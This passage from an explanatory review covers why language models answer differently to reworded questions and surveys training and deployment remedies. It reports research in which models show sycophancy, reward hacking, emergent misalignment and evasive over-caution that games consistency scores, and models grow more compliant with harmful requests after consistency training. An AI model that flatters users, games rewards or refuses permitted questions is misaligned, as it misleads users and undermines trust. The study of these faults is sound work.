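Here θ is the model's weights and *L* is its ordinary training score, where higher is better. The model gives reply *y*₁ to wording *x*₁ and reply *y*₂ to wording *x*₂. The function φ is 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they are not.

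In the earlier example, the model says "No" to the neutral form of the vitamin C question 70% of the time and to a neutral rewording 45% of the time. The two replies disagree 52% of the time, so the consistency term is −0.52. Training can improve the term to −0.46 by raising the second probability to 60%, but it can improve it more, to −0.26, by lowering the two probabilities to 20% and 10%. The term reaches its maximum of 0 if the model always says "No" or always says "Yes".

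The ordinary score has to break the tie. If the training data include the neutral form with the answer "no", that score raises the first probability, and the consistency term then raises the second. Training on one labelled wording can therefore correct the model's answers to unlabelled ones.

The term also rewards a model for being decisive, even when it has good reason to be unsure. A model that says "No" 70% of the time in both wordings isn't sensitive to wording, yet it scores −0.42 because two sampled replies still often disagree.

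Somebody also has to decide what counts as consistent. Pres and colleagues suggest that a judge model could check whether two prompts mean the same thing, and string matching could compare the replies. String matching has the same weakness here as in grading, since it would count "no" and "trials show it doesn't" as inconsistent.

### More wordings in the training data

The simplest method is to train the model on more wordings without changing the training objective. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* describes how the chip company does this for its Nemotron language models. On internal science and technology tests, the accuracy of early Nemotron versions varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on how the prompt was phrased. In one example, a model scored 82% with "Select the best answer" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?"

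The pipeline divides a prompt into a general instruction, a problem and an instruction about the answer's format. It changes the instructions but not the problem.

1. Engineers write five general instructions and ten format instructions, which combine into 50 pairs.
2. Software picks a tone, a level of strictness, a length, a sentence type, a subject area and an order for the parts, from 3,240 possible combinations.
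3. A language model writes new instructions to match.
4. Judge models check the results, for example whether the new format instruction still asks for the right format. Between 15 and 20% fail at least one of the pass-or-fail checks.
5. Software attaches the surviving prompts to existing training questions. A quarter of the questions get one standard prompt, and the other three-quarters get a random prompt from a pool of about 1,000.

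NVIDIA chose the 25/75 mix through internal tests. With too many standard prompts, the model remained sensitive to changes in the prompt, and with too few, it did worse on the standard format. The company does not report accuracy before and after the training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

It's also unclear how much of the 15-point swing came from changes in the facts the models gave. NVIDIA explains that small changes in wording made models put their answers in the wrong format, so the automatic scoring marked them wrong. Hua and colleagues found the same problem in published benchmarks. Training on varied instructions may mostly teach a model to follow formatting requests, which is useful but wouldn't make its answer about vitamin C more consistent.

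Other methods reword the question itself. Choi fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions paired with rewordings, and instructed them to restate the question, write their own rewording, and check that it led to the same option before answering. The training is meant to teach the model to make this check routinely. The check can catch an answer that depends on a particular phrase, but it will miss a wrong answer that the model gives to every wording.

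Yu and colleagues turned the confusing rewordings from Hallucination-R1 into training data and, in a small study, found that fine-tuning a model on them made it more accurate on reworded questions. This is one of the few results that directly concern factual questions, and it suggests that training on rewordings chosen to cause mistakes can help prevent them.

Faulty rewordings do more damage in training, however, than in testing, where they only make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. If the training data includes "Does vitamin C help with colds?" as a rewording of "Does vitamin C prevent colds?", with the answer "no", the model learns something false. Rewordings chosen because they cause mistakes are more likely to be faulty, so they need especially careful checking.

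### Penalties for diverging outputs

A developer can also penalise a model directly when its output probabilities differ between wordings. Sadrieh tested a method of this kind called PPCL. The model reads one example in several templates. For each template, the software averages the model's predictions over the tokens of the reference answer, then measures how far apart the averages are for every pair of templates. It adds the result to the ordinary loss. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

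$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. JS is zero if the two distributions are identical and at most about 0.69. Unlike the agreement term above, JS doesn't penalize a model for being equally uncertain under both wordings.

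The weakness of this penalty is that small differences in probability can still produce different answers. The vitamin C model gives "No" a probability of 70% under one wording and 45% under the other, yet the penalty is only about 0.03. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, the penalty would be almost zero, but with deterministic decoding the model would still answer "No" to one wording and "Yes" to the other.

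Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with types of task that weren't in the training data. PPCL made outputs more consistent on the types of task the models had trained on, but not on the new ones. The same was true of a method that aligns the model's internal representations of different templates.

This may be partly because PPCL compares predictions along the reference answer. At each step, the model receives the correct beginning of the reply and predicts only the next token. In use, the model continues from its own first token, which may be wrong. Sadrieh warns that a model can look consistent when measured along the reference answer while the replies it writes still differ.

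### Training toward agreement

Some methods use the model's agreement with itself as the training signal. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, had two models with 3 billion parameters do classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each task came in 4 to 15 templates. The training works as follows for each example:

1. The model answers under every template.
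2. If more than half of the templates get the same answer, that answer becomes the target. If there is no majority, the software skips the example.
3. The software trains the model to give the majority answer under every template.
4. It also picks out the templates that gave the majority answer most confidently, and pulls the model's probabilities under the other templates toward theirs.

On Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two templates got the same answer rose by an average of 11.6 points over 11 datasets. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for false alarms and misses, rose by 8.9 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gains were 14.2 and 8.0 points. Swarm distillation, an older method that trains a model to give similar outputs for different templates without first finding the majority answer, slightly reduced agreement on Qwen.

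Hejabi and colleagues also trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on the others. F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations, much better transfer than Sadrieh found for PPCL. The result slightly overstates the transfer because, for this test, they didn't train on the three datasets with the weakest results. The training itself uses no correct answers, but they used correct answers to choose which version of each model to keep.

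Kim and Kang (2026), in *CPC-GRPO*, use reinforcement learning without a majority vote. The model writes several replies to each wording of a request. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each reply under the *other* wordings, and rewards replies whose probability is high. A reply saying that vitamin C prevents colds earns little if it is likely only after "keep people from catching colds", while a reply saying the opposite earns a lot if it is likely after every wording. The score leaves out the wording that produced the reply, because a model usually assigns high probability to its own reply to a prompt.

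Kim and Kang report strong gains with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on RobustAlpacaEval, a set of reworded requests. The models' average scores on science questions, algebra problems and programming were also about the same as or higher than those of models trained with comparable methods. Both models are small, like most in this research, so it is uncertain how much the method would help a frontier model.

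A third method applies a similar idea to chatbots that look up documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewords a query in several ways and rewards each reply for resembling the replies to the other versions. Unlike the other methods, it addresses the inconsistency that can arise when different wordings retrieve different documents. But resemblance is a cruder aim than agreement on facts. Depending on how the software measures resemblance, the reward could also remove useful differences in detail and tone.

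### Merging conflicting updates

Sadrieh studied what happens during training when a model is trained on many wordings at once. For each example, the software computes a gradient, which lists how much to adjust each weight and in which direction. Different wordings of the same example produce different gradients, and ordinary training averages them.

In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights. Some disagreement becomes more likely as the number of wordings grows, and four gradients with random signs would conflict on 87.5% of the weights. The gradients pointed in broadly similar directions overall, but averaging them still reduced their size by about a fifth.

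Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for combining separately trained models. It computes a gradient for each wording and discards the smallest 20% of the entries. For each weight, it then chooses a direction based on the remaining entries, giving larger ones more influence, and averages only the entries that match that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.2 to one weight, ordinary training uses their average, +0.3. Prompt-TIES drops the −0.2 and uses +0.55. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random instead of discarding the smallest.

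On the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance in scores between wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. The other methods in the comparison improved average accuracy, and training on many templates improved it most, but none reliably reduced this variance. Sadrieh therefore recommends varied data to improve overall performance and merged gradients to make scores on individual examples more consistent.

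The weaker benefit in the two models with 8 billion parameters could come from their size or from the way they were trained. To save computing power, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights in these models, but adjusted all the weights of the two small ones. The variance could also miss some harm from training, because it covers only examples that a model gets right in at least one wording. This keeps a model that is nearly always wrong from looking consistent, but an example drops out of the measure if training turns it from sometimes right to always wrong. The small loss of accuracy suggests that this didn't happen often.

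### Instructions and questions

Most of this evidence comes from varying the instructions around a task. NVIDIA's pipeline leaves the problem itself unchanged. Sadrieh uses templates that present the same material in different ways, as do Hejabi and colleagues. Choi, Yu and colleagues, and the work on document retrieval reword the user's actual question. Kim and Kang reword whole requests, which may not ask for facts.

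Rewording an instruction can cause a different fault from rewording a question. A model that misunderstands "Choose the correct option" needs to learn what the instruction means. But a model that answers differently when "prevent colds" becomes "keep people from catching colds" may know the fact and fail to retrieve it, so practice with instructions might not help. Sadrieh and Hejabi and colleagues made models steadier on language tasks, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that the same methods would reduce the flips that Faghih and colleagues found on factual questions.

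### Training against leaning cues

Neutral rewordings of a question give a developer no reason to trust one version over another, so agreement between them doesn't show which answer is right. Wordings that hint at an answer are easier to train against, because the developer can trust the version without the hint. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used this to reduce sycophancy in four open Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

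The researchers paired multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Their first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model answers the question without the user's preference, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer when the preference is included. For the vitamin C question, the model would answer the neutral form and then learn to give the same answer when the user adds "I'm sure it does".

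Their second method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads each token. The software records the activations for the clean question and trains the model to reproduce them when the cue is present:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over } l, t \text{ of } \left\lVert h_{l,t}(\text{with cue}) - h^{\text{start}}_{l,t}(\text{clean}) \right\rVert^2$$

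Here *h* is the activation in layer *l* at token *t*, and "start" means the clean activations come from the model before training. The loss covers only the ending the two prompts share, because training on every token made the models behave erratically.

Before trying ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean question into the model as it read the version with the cue. Gemma 2 2B then avoided sycophancy on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying activations at only one layer raised the figure to just 65%, so the user's opinion evidently affects the answer through many parts of the model.

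After training, they tested the models on MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion from the user. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Neither harmed accuracy on the ordinary questions, and BCT slightly improved it in the two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on replies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. This generally did less than BCT to reduce sycophancy and preserve accuracy, which supports their case for having a model generate fresh targets for itself.

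The test doesn't rule out that a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, since the user in training always prefers a wrong answer. Such a model would do well when the suggestion is wrong but badly when it is right. Accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal this, because those questions contain no suggestion. Some newer models already resist correct suggestions, so a fair test should include both correct and wrong suggestions.

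*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) later compared the two methods on five models, with more mixed results. ACT reduced the effect of biasing cues on MMLU answers by 97%, while BCT reduced it by only 5%. On 999 separate sycophancy questions from Anthropic, ACT lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 90% to 80%, and BCT lowered it to 78%. A rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy. ACT seems to have taught the models to ignore cues like those used on MMLU without removing a more general tendency to agree.

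### When the majority is wrong

The most serious objection to training for agreement is that it can make a model consistently wrong. Suppose that, in the earlier grid of five questions in four wordings, training makes the model give its majority answer in every wording. Question A was already right in all four. B and C were right in three and become right in all four. D was right in two and wrong in two, so it has no majority answer and doesn't change. E stays wrong. Average accuracy rises from 60 to 70%, and strict accuracy from 20 to 60%.

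Suppose the model had originally got D right in only one wording. Training would remove that right answer as well, leaving no wording of D that gets a correct answer. Any-wording accuracy would fall from 80 to 60%. Average accuracy would still rise from 55 to 60% because of the gains on B and C, so a reader who sees only the average can miss this kind of loss.

The individual datasets in Hejabi and colleagues' study contain examples of both outcomes.

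| Task and model | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze), Qwen | 85.2 | 97.3 | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another (ANLI R1), Qwen | 52.3 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC), Qwen | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| Whether a word keeps its meaning (WiC), Qwen | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
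| Whether a word keeps its meaning (WiC), Llama | 59.5 | 65.1 | 35.4 | 29.8 |

In the last three rows, agreement rose while F1 fell. Qwen's losses are small enough to be noise, but Llama's F1 on WiC fell 5.6 points while its agreement rose by the same amount. Qwen's majority answers were least reliable on the tasks where it was weakest, as one would expect. Agreement is a good guide to truth only when a model is mostly right.

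Research on mathematics has examined the same failure more closely. In a popular form of reinforcement learning without an answer key, a model attempts a problem many times and the software rewards the attempts that match the most common answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the most common answer is false, the software rewards the attempts that repeat it and gives nothing to the correct ones. The model then gives the false answer more often, which increases its majority and makes it harder to correct. False majorities are much more common on harder problems.

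Pan, Yan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap" in *CoVerRL*. As the model's answers become more uniform, fewer alternatives remain that could expose an error. *TRUER* (2026) found that late in one training run on competition problems, 82% of reward mistakes were rewards given to wrong answers. The rest were rewards withheld from correct answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work in which this kind of training improved a model at first and then caused its performance to collapse.

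These experiments repeat one wording rather than comparing several. Taking the majority answer across several wordings should help somewhat, because an error that depends on a particular phrase will be outvoted. It won't protect against popular misconceptions, which tend to produce the same wrong answer in every wording.

### Training models that already have a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects faults that a model already has. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, producing 108 flawed models. Then they applied seven consistency methods and measured whether the fault grew or shrank.

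Five of the methods create new training examples from the model's own output. For instance, one keeps the reply the model is most confident in, and another has the model revise its draft. The other two methods are BCT and ACT.

The sycophantic models were trained on examples in which a user gives a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirms it. In the test, the user gives a wrong one, such as 8 for 48 and 18, and a sycophantic model confirms that too. The other faults were reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task; emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about a narrow topic makes a model harmful more broadly; and reliance on an irrelevant pattern, such as the mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review. The last two columns of the table give the average change in how often the fault appeared.

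| Fault | Runs in which it shrank, all methods | Change with ACT (points) | Change with BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Irrelevant pattern | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy increased in most runs, while reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually decreased. The increase in sycophancy with BCT could be due to chance, but the increase with ACT is unlikely to be.

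Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how stable a fault is. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, so the training examples they produced for themselves repeated it. The reward-hacking models behaved in many different ways, and pressure toward agreement disrupted them. To check this, the researchers had a small and a large model generate training examples for the same prompts. The two models' outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

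Africa and Mani also looked for the step that causes the change, and they conclude that much of the effect comes simply from training on a model's own output. Generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score could make a fault grow if flawed replies tended to score higher. But flawed replies scored about the same as sound ones in most cases, and generating a single reply with no selection reduced reward hacking as much as choosing among several.

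A control experiment complicates that conclusion for sycophancy. Training models on their own most likely replies, without any scoring or revision, reduced reward hacking but hardly changed sycophancy (−0.7 points). Having a model revise its drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, and keeping its most confident reply raised it by 4.2. So self-training seems to weaken the unstable faults, while scoring or revising seems to strengthen sycophancy. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the results varied so much between runs.

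The findings seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, who used BCT and ACT to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that the earlier study began with ordinary models, whose replies to clean questions were usually sound. Both methods copy the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, so they spread that behaviour whether it is good or bad. This is probably right in general, but it doesn't fully explain this case, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no suggestion to agree with.

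The danger also looks smaller for models like the ones people use. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterward. That seems sensible, although the faults in their experiment were artificial and none was an ordinary factual error.

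### Useless caution

A model can also avoid contradicting itself by never committing to an answer. If it answers every wording of the vitamin C question with "It depends on the person, so ask a doctor", it gets the highest possible consistency score. Pres and colleagues warn that training could make models overly conservative in this way. They suggest combining consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or adding it at the end of training while limiting how much the model's behaviour can change.

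Consistency training might make models too cautious. A consistency score can reward evasion, since Llama-3.1 8B, without this training, had the fewest conflicts on SimpleQA because it declined almost every question. In Africa and Mani's experiments, however, the models became less guarded. After consistency training, their average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Refusing a harmful request is different from hedging about a fact, so this doesn't rule out excessive caution on factual questions. It does suggest that the effect of training on caution is hard to predict, and that developers should count evasive answers before and after training.

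### Combining consistency with the truth

All of these risks come from rewarding agreement without checking whether the answer is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) observes that methods that learn from a model's own confidence or consistency reinforce what the model already prefers. The remedy is to add some evidence about what is true during training.

In mathematics, software can check whether an answer is correct. *JURY-RL* selects the most common answer among a model's attempts but rewards it only if the proof checker Lean verifies it. If the check is inconclusive, the method discards that answer and spreads a neutral signal over the others, so training doesn't reinforce an unproved majority answer. Pan and colleagues instead train one model to alternate between solving problems and checking solutions. This needs no outside tool, but a model that has a misconception may also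 approve solutions that contain it.

Training on factual questions needs a source of truth, such as a verified answer or a reliable document. For vitamin C, that could be the Cochrane review. A reward model, which scores replies by how good they seem, is not a good substitute. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose training examples, sycophancy grew there too.

A developer who has checked the model's answer to the neutral form of a question can use consistency training to teach the model to give the same answer to twenty other wordings of the question, without checking each one. This should work best when the model has learned a fact but retrieves it only for some wordings, as frontier models often seem to do with facts from Wikipedia.

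The combination can't correct answers that nobody has checked, which include the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot. And if the verified answer is out of date, or leaves out the exception for marathon runners, the model will repeat the mistake however the question is worded.

Guessing needs a different remedy. If a model has no reliable information about an obscure date, training it to give the same date in every wording makes it repeat a date that is probably wrong, and removes the conflicting answers that showed there was a problem. It would be better to train the model to say how unsure it is, and to express the same uncertainty in every wording. Pres and colleagues describe an objective for this, which rewards a model when its stated confidence in answering a question matches how often its answers are correct. Training with this objective requires the correct answers, whereas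 comparing two replies does not.

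## What users and deployers can do without retraining

Users and deployers usually can't change a model's weights, so they have to work with the question and the material around it.

### How well people phrase their questions

Advice on prompting assumes that people can learn to ask better questions. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* recommends asking a chatbot to turn a statement into a question before answering it, and calls for more teaching of digital skills. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using technical vocabulary and giving explicit instructions. The advice to use technical vocabulary suits the public poorly, because people who know terms like "ascorbic acid prophylaxis" probably have less need of the answer.

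A randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK suggests that people struggle even when the model has the information they need. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford gave participants medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a GP. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, their usual sources, such as a search engine. The table gives the results from the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026).

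| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

The 60-point drop in the first column reflects much more than wording. When the researchers read 30 of the conversations, they found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. Leaving out a symptom changes the question itself. The models also gave some misleading replies, and participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* also lists very different answers to slightly different questions among the problems, so wording did play a part. But these figures don't separate its effect from the other causes.

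The three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. People also have less to leave out of a question like the one about vitamin C. The trial is still strong evidence that a model's score on complete, well-written questions can greatly overstate how much the model helps its users.

Technical experience doesn't guarantee success either. In 2023 Zamfirescu-Pereira, Yang and colleagues followed ten people as they tried to build a tutorial chatbot by writing prompts. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the researchers concluded that such users "struggle to make robust, systematic progress". Ten people are too few to show whether the programmers did better, and models have improved since. The participants were building a product, so the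 result should concern small deployers as much as users. Neither study tested how much a good course in prompting would help.

### Spotting a bad wording in advance

Teaching people to avoid bad wordings will work only if those wordings share a recognisable feature. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, looked for such a feature. They took a varied set of user requests, had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each, and corrected these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the replies of seven models with its own. Llama-2-70B won 29% of these comparisons on average, but would have won 55% with the best wording of each request and 9% with the worst.

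The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. The three Llama-2 models shared the same worst wording on about 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. With eleven wordings, chance alone would produce about 0.8% and 9%. Cao and colleagues also compared how the seven models ranked all eleven wordings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.24, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.1 between pairs of models. Phrasing advice developed for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

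Cao and colleagues found that access to the model didn't help much in predicting which wording would work better. Predictions based on the probability the model assigned to the text and on its internal activations were close to chance. They also asked four models to choose which of two wordings would help them give a better reply. The models chose correctly 50 to 53% of the time, and at most 59% when the pair was the best and worst wordings. Noise may explain part of this failure, because a wording can rank worst of eleven partly by happening to get a poor reply or a harsh verdict, which no method could predict from the words.

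In a larger test, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, 2025) collected 11,469 factual questions from the TriviaQA and HotpotQA benchmarks and had models write nine variations of each. The task was to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-NeMo would answer a particular wording correctly.

On TriviaQA, the best predictor was right about 66% of the time. The two models answered slightly under half of the wordings correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 52 to 55% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the highest prediction accuracy was 71%. But the reported scores imply that the models answered only about 11% of those wordings correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time. Llama's predictions of its own success were particularly poor. It predicted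 success on about 97% of the TriviaQA wordings and succeeded on about 48%.

Even the 66% probably overstates how well anyone can spot a bad wording, because a predictor can do fairly well by recognising hard questions, even if it can't tell which wording of the same question will fail. Users have even less information than the predictor. Deployers can't simply filter out the bad wordings, so whatever they build has to work without identifying them.

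### Changing the searcher or the search tool

People's choice of words also tends to follow their beliefs. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then wrote a search term for it. Those who leaned toward thinking it healthy tended to search for benefits, and those who leaned toward thinking it unhealthy tended to search for risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm their belief, so most of this bias in search terms seems to be unintentional.

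The wording of a search can also affect what people do. In a laboratory study, researchers randomly assigned 346 Dutch students to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Afterwards, 52% of the benefits group and 36% of the risks group chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one.

Leung and Urminsky first tried to help the searchers. Having people do a second search did not weaken the link between their prior and final beliefs. Asking them beforehand to consider how the opposite search might have changed their minds worked better. The researchers assigned people to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks, and gave some of them this reminder. The two groups' final beliefs were 0.87 points apart on a seven-point scale with the reminder, compared with 1.67 points without it.

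In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half received replies from a version of ChatGPT instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and half from a version instructed to give a balanced view with several perspectives. The group given balanced replies was 0.58 points more positive about ageing afterwards and found the replies just as useful and relevant. A deployer could add the balanced-view instruction to the system prompt without any extra queries.

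Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than relying on the user, but their experiments support this less directly than that suggests. The reminder study measured the gap between people with opposite search terms, while the chatbot study measured an average shift in one direction, so the two results aren't comparable. The reminder nearly halved the gap, which is a large effect for one question. And when the researchers had people use a broad search term in place of their own, the weight of earlier beliefs fell only from 0.64 to 0.55. The better argument for changing the tool is practical, since the change reaches people who don't realise that their question favours one answer. Even a reminder has to be supplied by someone, most likely the deployer.

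A belief can also change without becoming more accurate. "Caffeine health benefits" and "caffeine health risks" are different questions, and a fair summary of both is a good reply to someone who wants to know about caffeine. But a chatbot that gave arguments for and against using vitamin C to prevent colds could make a well-studied question look unsettled.

### Rewriting the question

The simplest way to change the question itself is to have a model rewrite it first, but this can lower performance. When Cao and colleagues let three Llama-2 models rewrite requests freely, average performance fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, with Llama-2-70B dropping from 29% to 16%. The models could barely distinguish good wordings from bad ones, which makes the drop less surprising.

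Xie and colleagues told the rewriting model to add technical terms and explicit instructions. They tested this on six kinds of task, with 2,000 samples of each, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 to 100. The spread of scores shrank on all six, by 23 to 53%. The average score rose for code, mathematics, logic puzzles and format conversion, but fell from 78.9 to 72.6 for creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 for health.

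They attribute the lower health scores to a loss of stylistic freedom and consider more predictable answers worth that loss. That may be right, but accuracy had the largest weight in the judge's score, so the answers may also have become slightly less accurate. Some of the recipe's stability also comes from changing the request. In their example, "Write a python function to sort a list" becomes an instruction to use QuickSort, which the user never asked for, and to return a new list. Replies to the second version will naturally be more alike.

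For factual questions, a deployer should probably make a smaller change that stops the wording from favoring an answer and adds nothing else, as in the remedy that turns a statement into a question. A question with a false presupposition needs slightly more rewriting. "How much vitamin C do I need to take regularly to prevent colds?" could become "Does taking vitamin C regularly prevent colds, and if so, how much do I need?" The new version still asks for the dose but no longer assumes that vitamin C prevents colds.

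### Rewording and answering in one reply

Faghih and colleagues tried a method that needs only one prompt, which they call self-paraphrasing. The model writes several rewordings of the question, uses them to understand what the user wants, and then gives one final answer. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA and report that performance improved for six. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before and after self-paraphrasing. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out questions the model declined.

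| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
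| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

The improvement from self-paraphrasing counts only if wrong answers carry no penalty. Qwen3 8B's right answers rose by 1.3 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28 points, or about 22 new errors for each new right answer. GPT-3.5 made about nine new errors for each new right answer. Most of these models had been declining questions they couldn't answer, and after self-paraphrasing they guessed.

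GPT-4.1 is the exception, with 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o, the only model counted as a failure, arguably improved too. It gave fewer right answers, but its wrong answers fell by 6.6 points, so the answers it did give were more trustworthy. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o improved overall.

It isn't clear why the others stopped declining. The prompt includes two instructions to say when the model doesn't know, but it ends with a request for "a single final answer", which may encourage the model to answer anyway. Writing several versions of a question may also make an obscure subject look more familiar. Without a control in which the models write something else of the same length before answering, the gains can't be credited to the rewordings. A deployer who tries this method should track the number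 of wrong answers at least as closely as the number of right ones.

### Taking a vote

Voting doesn't require anyone to identify the bad wording. The model receives several wordings, and the most common answer wins. Cao and colleagues used a version that works token by token. At each step, the software averages the probabilities that the model gives under all *k* wordings:

$$P(\text{token}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k} P(\text{token} \mid \text{wording } w,\ \text{reply so far})$$

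Voting over all the wordings raised Llama-2-70B's result with the worst wording from 9% to 31%. Much of that increase is automatic, because the vote produces a single reply, which makes the worst, best and average results identical. The fair comparison is with the earlier average of 29%, so the gain was about 2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 3 points, and the 13-billion-parameter model lost nearly 7.

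The majority votes that Faghih and colleagues calculated support the same conclusion. On school maths, the majority was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models, by 2.0 to 5.1 points, although some of that gain probably comes from outvoting answers to faulty rewordings. On TruthfulQA, the difference ranged from a 2.3-point loss to a 2.3-point gain. On SimpleQA, only GPT-4.1 gained, by 1 point. These figures may understate the benefit of voting on factual questions, because they count all wrong answers as the same answer. If four replies name the right person and five each name a different wrong person, the calculation treats the majority as wrong, but a real vote would pick the right person.

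The stronger argument for voting is that it gives different users the same answer more often. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in any wording, and the replies are independent. Two users will then both be right or both be wrong 68% of the time. If each user instead gets the majority answer from five rewordings, that rises to about 89%. Voting does not remove a bias that all the wordings share. It also would not make users agree perfectly, because in practice the software would base its rewordings on each user's own question.

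All of this costs extra queries. The counts below assume that one call can write all the rewordings and that another compares the answers.

| Method | Calls to a model per question |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1 |
| Rewording and answering in one reply | 1, with a longer reply |
| Rewriting the question, then answering | 2 |
| Vote over the original and four rewordings | 7 |
| The same vote, with a check that each rewording keeps the meaning | 11 |

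A deployer can generate the five answers at the same time, so the delay grows less than the bill. Another option is to start with two wordings and ask the other three only if the first two answers disagree. If that happened on 15% of questions, for example, the average would be about 4.6 calls instead of 7. The deployer can also use the disagreement to warn users that an answer is uncertain.

### Documents that change with the wording

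Retrieval is another source of inconsistency. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* gives the example of a bank customer who might ask "How do I close my savings account?" or might ask what steps to take to shut it down.

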